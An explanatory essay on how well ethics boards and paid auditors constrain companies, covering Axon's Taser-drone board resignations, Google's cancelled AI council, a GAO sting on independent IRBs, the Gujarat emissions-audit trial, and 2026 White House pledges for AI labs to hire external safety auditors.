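Axon's ethics board broke with the company over a drone armed with a Taser. The board spent more than a year on the project, then voted 8–4 in the spring of 2022 against even a small pilot in which police would have used the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. On June 2, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones and surveillance cameras in schools and other public places. Axon had promised to consult the board first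 but did not. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, told The Markup for *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public.

Nine members resigned on June 6. The board had 12 members according to The Markup, which fits the 8–4 vote, but 11 according to Schuett and colleagues. Axon said on the day of the resignations that it was halting the project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). The vote alone had not stopped Axon, so the public resignations probably mattered more, though the plan had also alarmed people outside the board.

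Axon had only paused its work on Taser drones. By April 2023 it was again describing "less-lethal" robots as a long-term opportunity, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. It had also replaced the board with an advisory council led by one of its own executive vice presidents. The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website. Axon said in its 2022–2023 annual report that it had not shipped a Taser drone to any client.

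The facial recognition decision lasted longer. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced that up to 50 officers would start wearing the new Axon cameras on December 3, 2025. The cameras look for about 7,000 people on two watchlists, according to Police1's *Canada PD pilot program tests bodycams equipped with facial recognition technology*. Officers don't see the matches during the trial, and staff check them for accuracy at the station. Smith calls this research rather than a product launch. Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada*. Even so, if Axon would otherwise have gone ahead in 2019, the delay was about six years, a substantial effect for a board that could only advise.

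Google cancelled its AI ethics council before the council gave any advice. The company announced the eight members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, soon withdrew. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*, thousands of employees signed a letter demanding that Google remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration.

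Google ended the council on April 4, in an update to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Google had planned four council meetings that year and a public report. Bryson (2019), a council member, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that at its first meeting the council was to spend a whole day looking for weaknesses in Google's proposed facial recognition policy. The episode shows that a dispute over members can end a board before it first meets, but it is not evidence about whether companies take advice.

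Members of Axon's ethics board saw products long before launch and knew the company well enough to notice when it broke its word. When a company hires the Northeastern board for a single question, the subcommittee sees only what the client brings and may never learn what the client did next. Its members also can't put much pressure on the client by resigning, because their job is nearly over anyway and the public may not know that the client hired them.

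The single-case arrangement has advantages too. Axon could replace its board and Google could dissolve its council, but an unhappy client of the Northeastern Board can only stop hiring it. A dispute over one member is also less likely to end the whole service, since the chairs can choose other people for the case. A company that pays for an answer to its own question may be more willing to listen than Axon was when its board advised it about drones.

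Having the attention of decision-makers may matter more than being outside the company. Microsoft's in-house ethics committee, Aether, included senior leaders from its engineering, research, consulting and legal divisions. According to Biometric Update's *Tech giants and civil society seek to institutionalize AI ethics*, the committee's recommendations led Microsoft to block significant sales. The article does not name the sales, so it is hard to judge their value or whether Microsoft had other reasons to refuse them.

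Outside advice could even make a company less careful. The law firm CMS warned in *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018) that a board might take responsibility for ethics away from everyone else in the business. Schuett and colleagues thought that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they relied on the board. Neither gives an example, but the danger seems greatest when advisers give advice only once and engineers keep changing the product.

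### When the client pays the reviewer

Enderle wanted an ethics adviser to be "incorruptible", yet the Board's clients pay for its advice. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use direct funding as leverage over a board. Meta reduces this risk by paying several years in advance into a trust that funds the Oversight Board. Clients who each buy a few weeks of advice could hardly do the same. Two tests from other fields show what can happen when reviewers depend on the people they review.

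The first was an undercover operation by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Kutz (2009), who directed its special investigations, described it to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. His team invented a company and a device that would supposedly help women heal after surgery. They forged a researcher's résumé and medical license, then asked three independent IRBs to approve tests on people. Independent IRBs are private boards separate from the companies whose studies they review.

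One IRB approved the study unanimously after asking for minor edits, including a simpler consent form. It described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". It had accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device. A search of the agency's public database would have shown that the claim was false. The other two IRBs asked for so much more information, such as the results of the made-up animal tests, that the investigators gave up. An employee of one called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three questioned the forged résumé or license.

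ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the lenient board as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast soon announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

The investigators deliberately chose IRBs with light paperwork, so one approval out of three is not a failure rate. They also didn't test any university IRBs for comparison, so the operation can't show that fees caused the lapse. But it shows how widely paid reviewers can differ on the same file, which is useful to a client who wants an easy reviewer. The investigators also advertised a fake IRB with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries.

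The Board's clients don't need its approval, so they have less reason to look for a lenient adviser. A company that wants to find its own mistakes gains nothing from leniency, but one that wants something reassuring to show investors might.

The lesson about checking facts applies more directly. Schuett and colleagues recommend that outside boards compare several sources, because they depend on public information and whatever the company decides to share. If a client claims in its slides that a model passed its bias tests, the subcommittee should ask for the data.

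Even IRBs rarely face outside checks. GAO reported in 2023 that the United States had about 2,300 IRBs and that the government inspected few of them, with one agency aiming for only three or four routine inspections a year.

The second test was a randomized trial, so it is much better evidence about incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must have their emissions audited every year, and normally each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two nearly equal groups for the 2009 and 2010 audits. One group kept the old system, and the other got one with four changes.

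| Change in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent for the Board |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | The Board chooses the subcommittee, though not at random |
| Auditors got a flat fee from a central pool | The Institute could pay members the same whatever they conclude, but it hasn't published how it pays them |
| Independent engineers rechecked 20% of readings without warning | A second group of experts could review a sample of cases, but the Institute has announced nothing like this |
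| In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more | None, because ethical advice has no reading to match |

The flat fee was 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, less than an honest audit would usually cost, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

The researchers compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements at the same plants. Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they gave fewer false readings under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than a better choice of auditors. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

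The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show the effect of any one alone. Copying the flat fee without the surprise checks, for example, might do little. They also caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

The trial's findings apply best to the parts of ethics work that can be measured. A second team can rerun a bias audit to check whether a model makes more mistakes about lower-paid claimants, much as an engineer can take another sample from a chimney. But the team can't check in the same way whether the insurer was right to use a claimant's occupation.

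Auditors in Gujarat also sent their findings to a regulator that could fine a plant or cut off its electricity, and the researchers think this is why plants cleaned up. The Board reports to the client, so even honest advice may change nothing. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, drew a similar conclusion from his time there, telling The Markup that ethics was good, but "law needs to be a backstop".

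### From advisers to auditors

Recent research covers how companies handle AI ethics themselves more than it covers the effect of outside boards. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng and Balayn, 2026) reviews 161 studies that drew on interviews, surveys, workshops and other work with people in industry. These methods can show how employees deal with ethical problems, but they can't easily show what a company would have done without an adviser.

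*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight public commitments from 2023. The best scored 83.3% and the worst 13.3%, and companies did especially poorly on third-party reporting. The paper recommends that future commitments be clearly defined and publicly verifiable. The public could not verify a client's private promise to follow the Board's advice.

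In the newest commitments, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House on December 3, 2026, to hire an external auditor by December 31 "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by January 31, 2027.

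An ethics adviser such as the Northeastern Board might help a company decide how much risk to users is acceptable, while an auditor checks whether the company has kept to the limits it set. An audit is easier to verify than advice, but it can miss a problem that nobody thought to include in the standard. The six companies have also made their promise publicly, so outsiders can at least ask in January whether each has hired someone.

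Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the agreement's pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until January 31, a month after they hire the auditors, to put their minimum internal standards in place, so the auditors may start before there is much to check.

And the companies will hire their own auditors, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. That system was stricter on paper than the White House agreement, because audits were compulsory, a plant could keep the same audit firm for only three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for false reports. Nearly three in ten readings were still falsely reported as within the limit.
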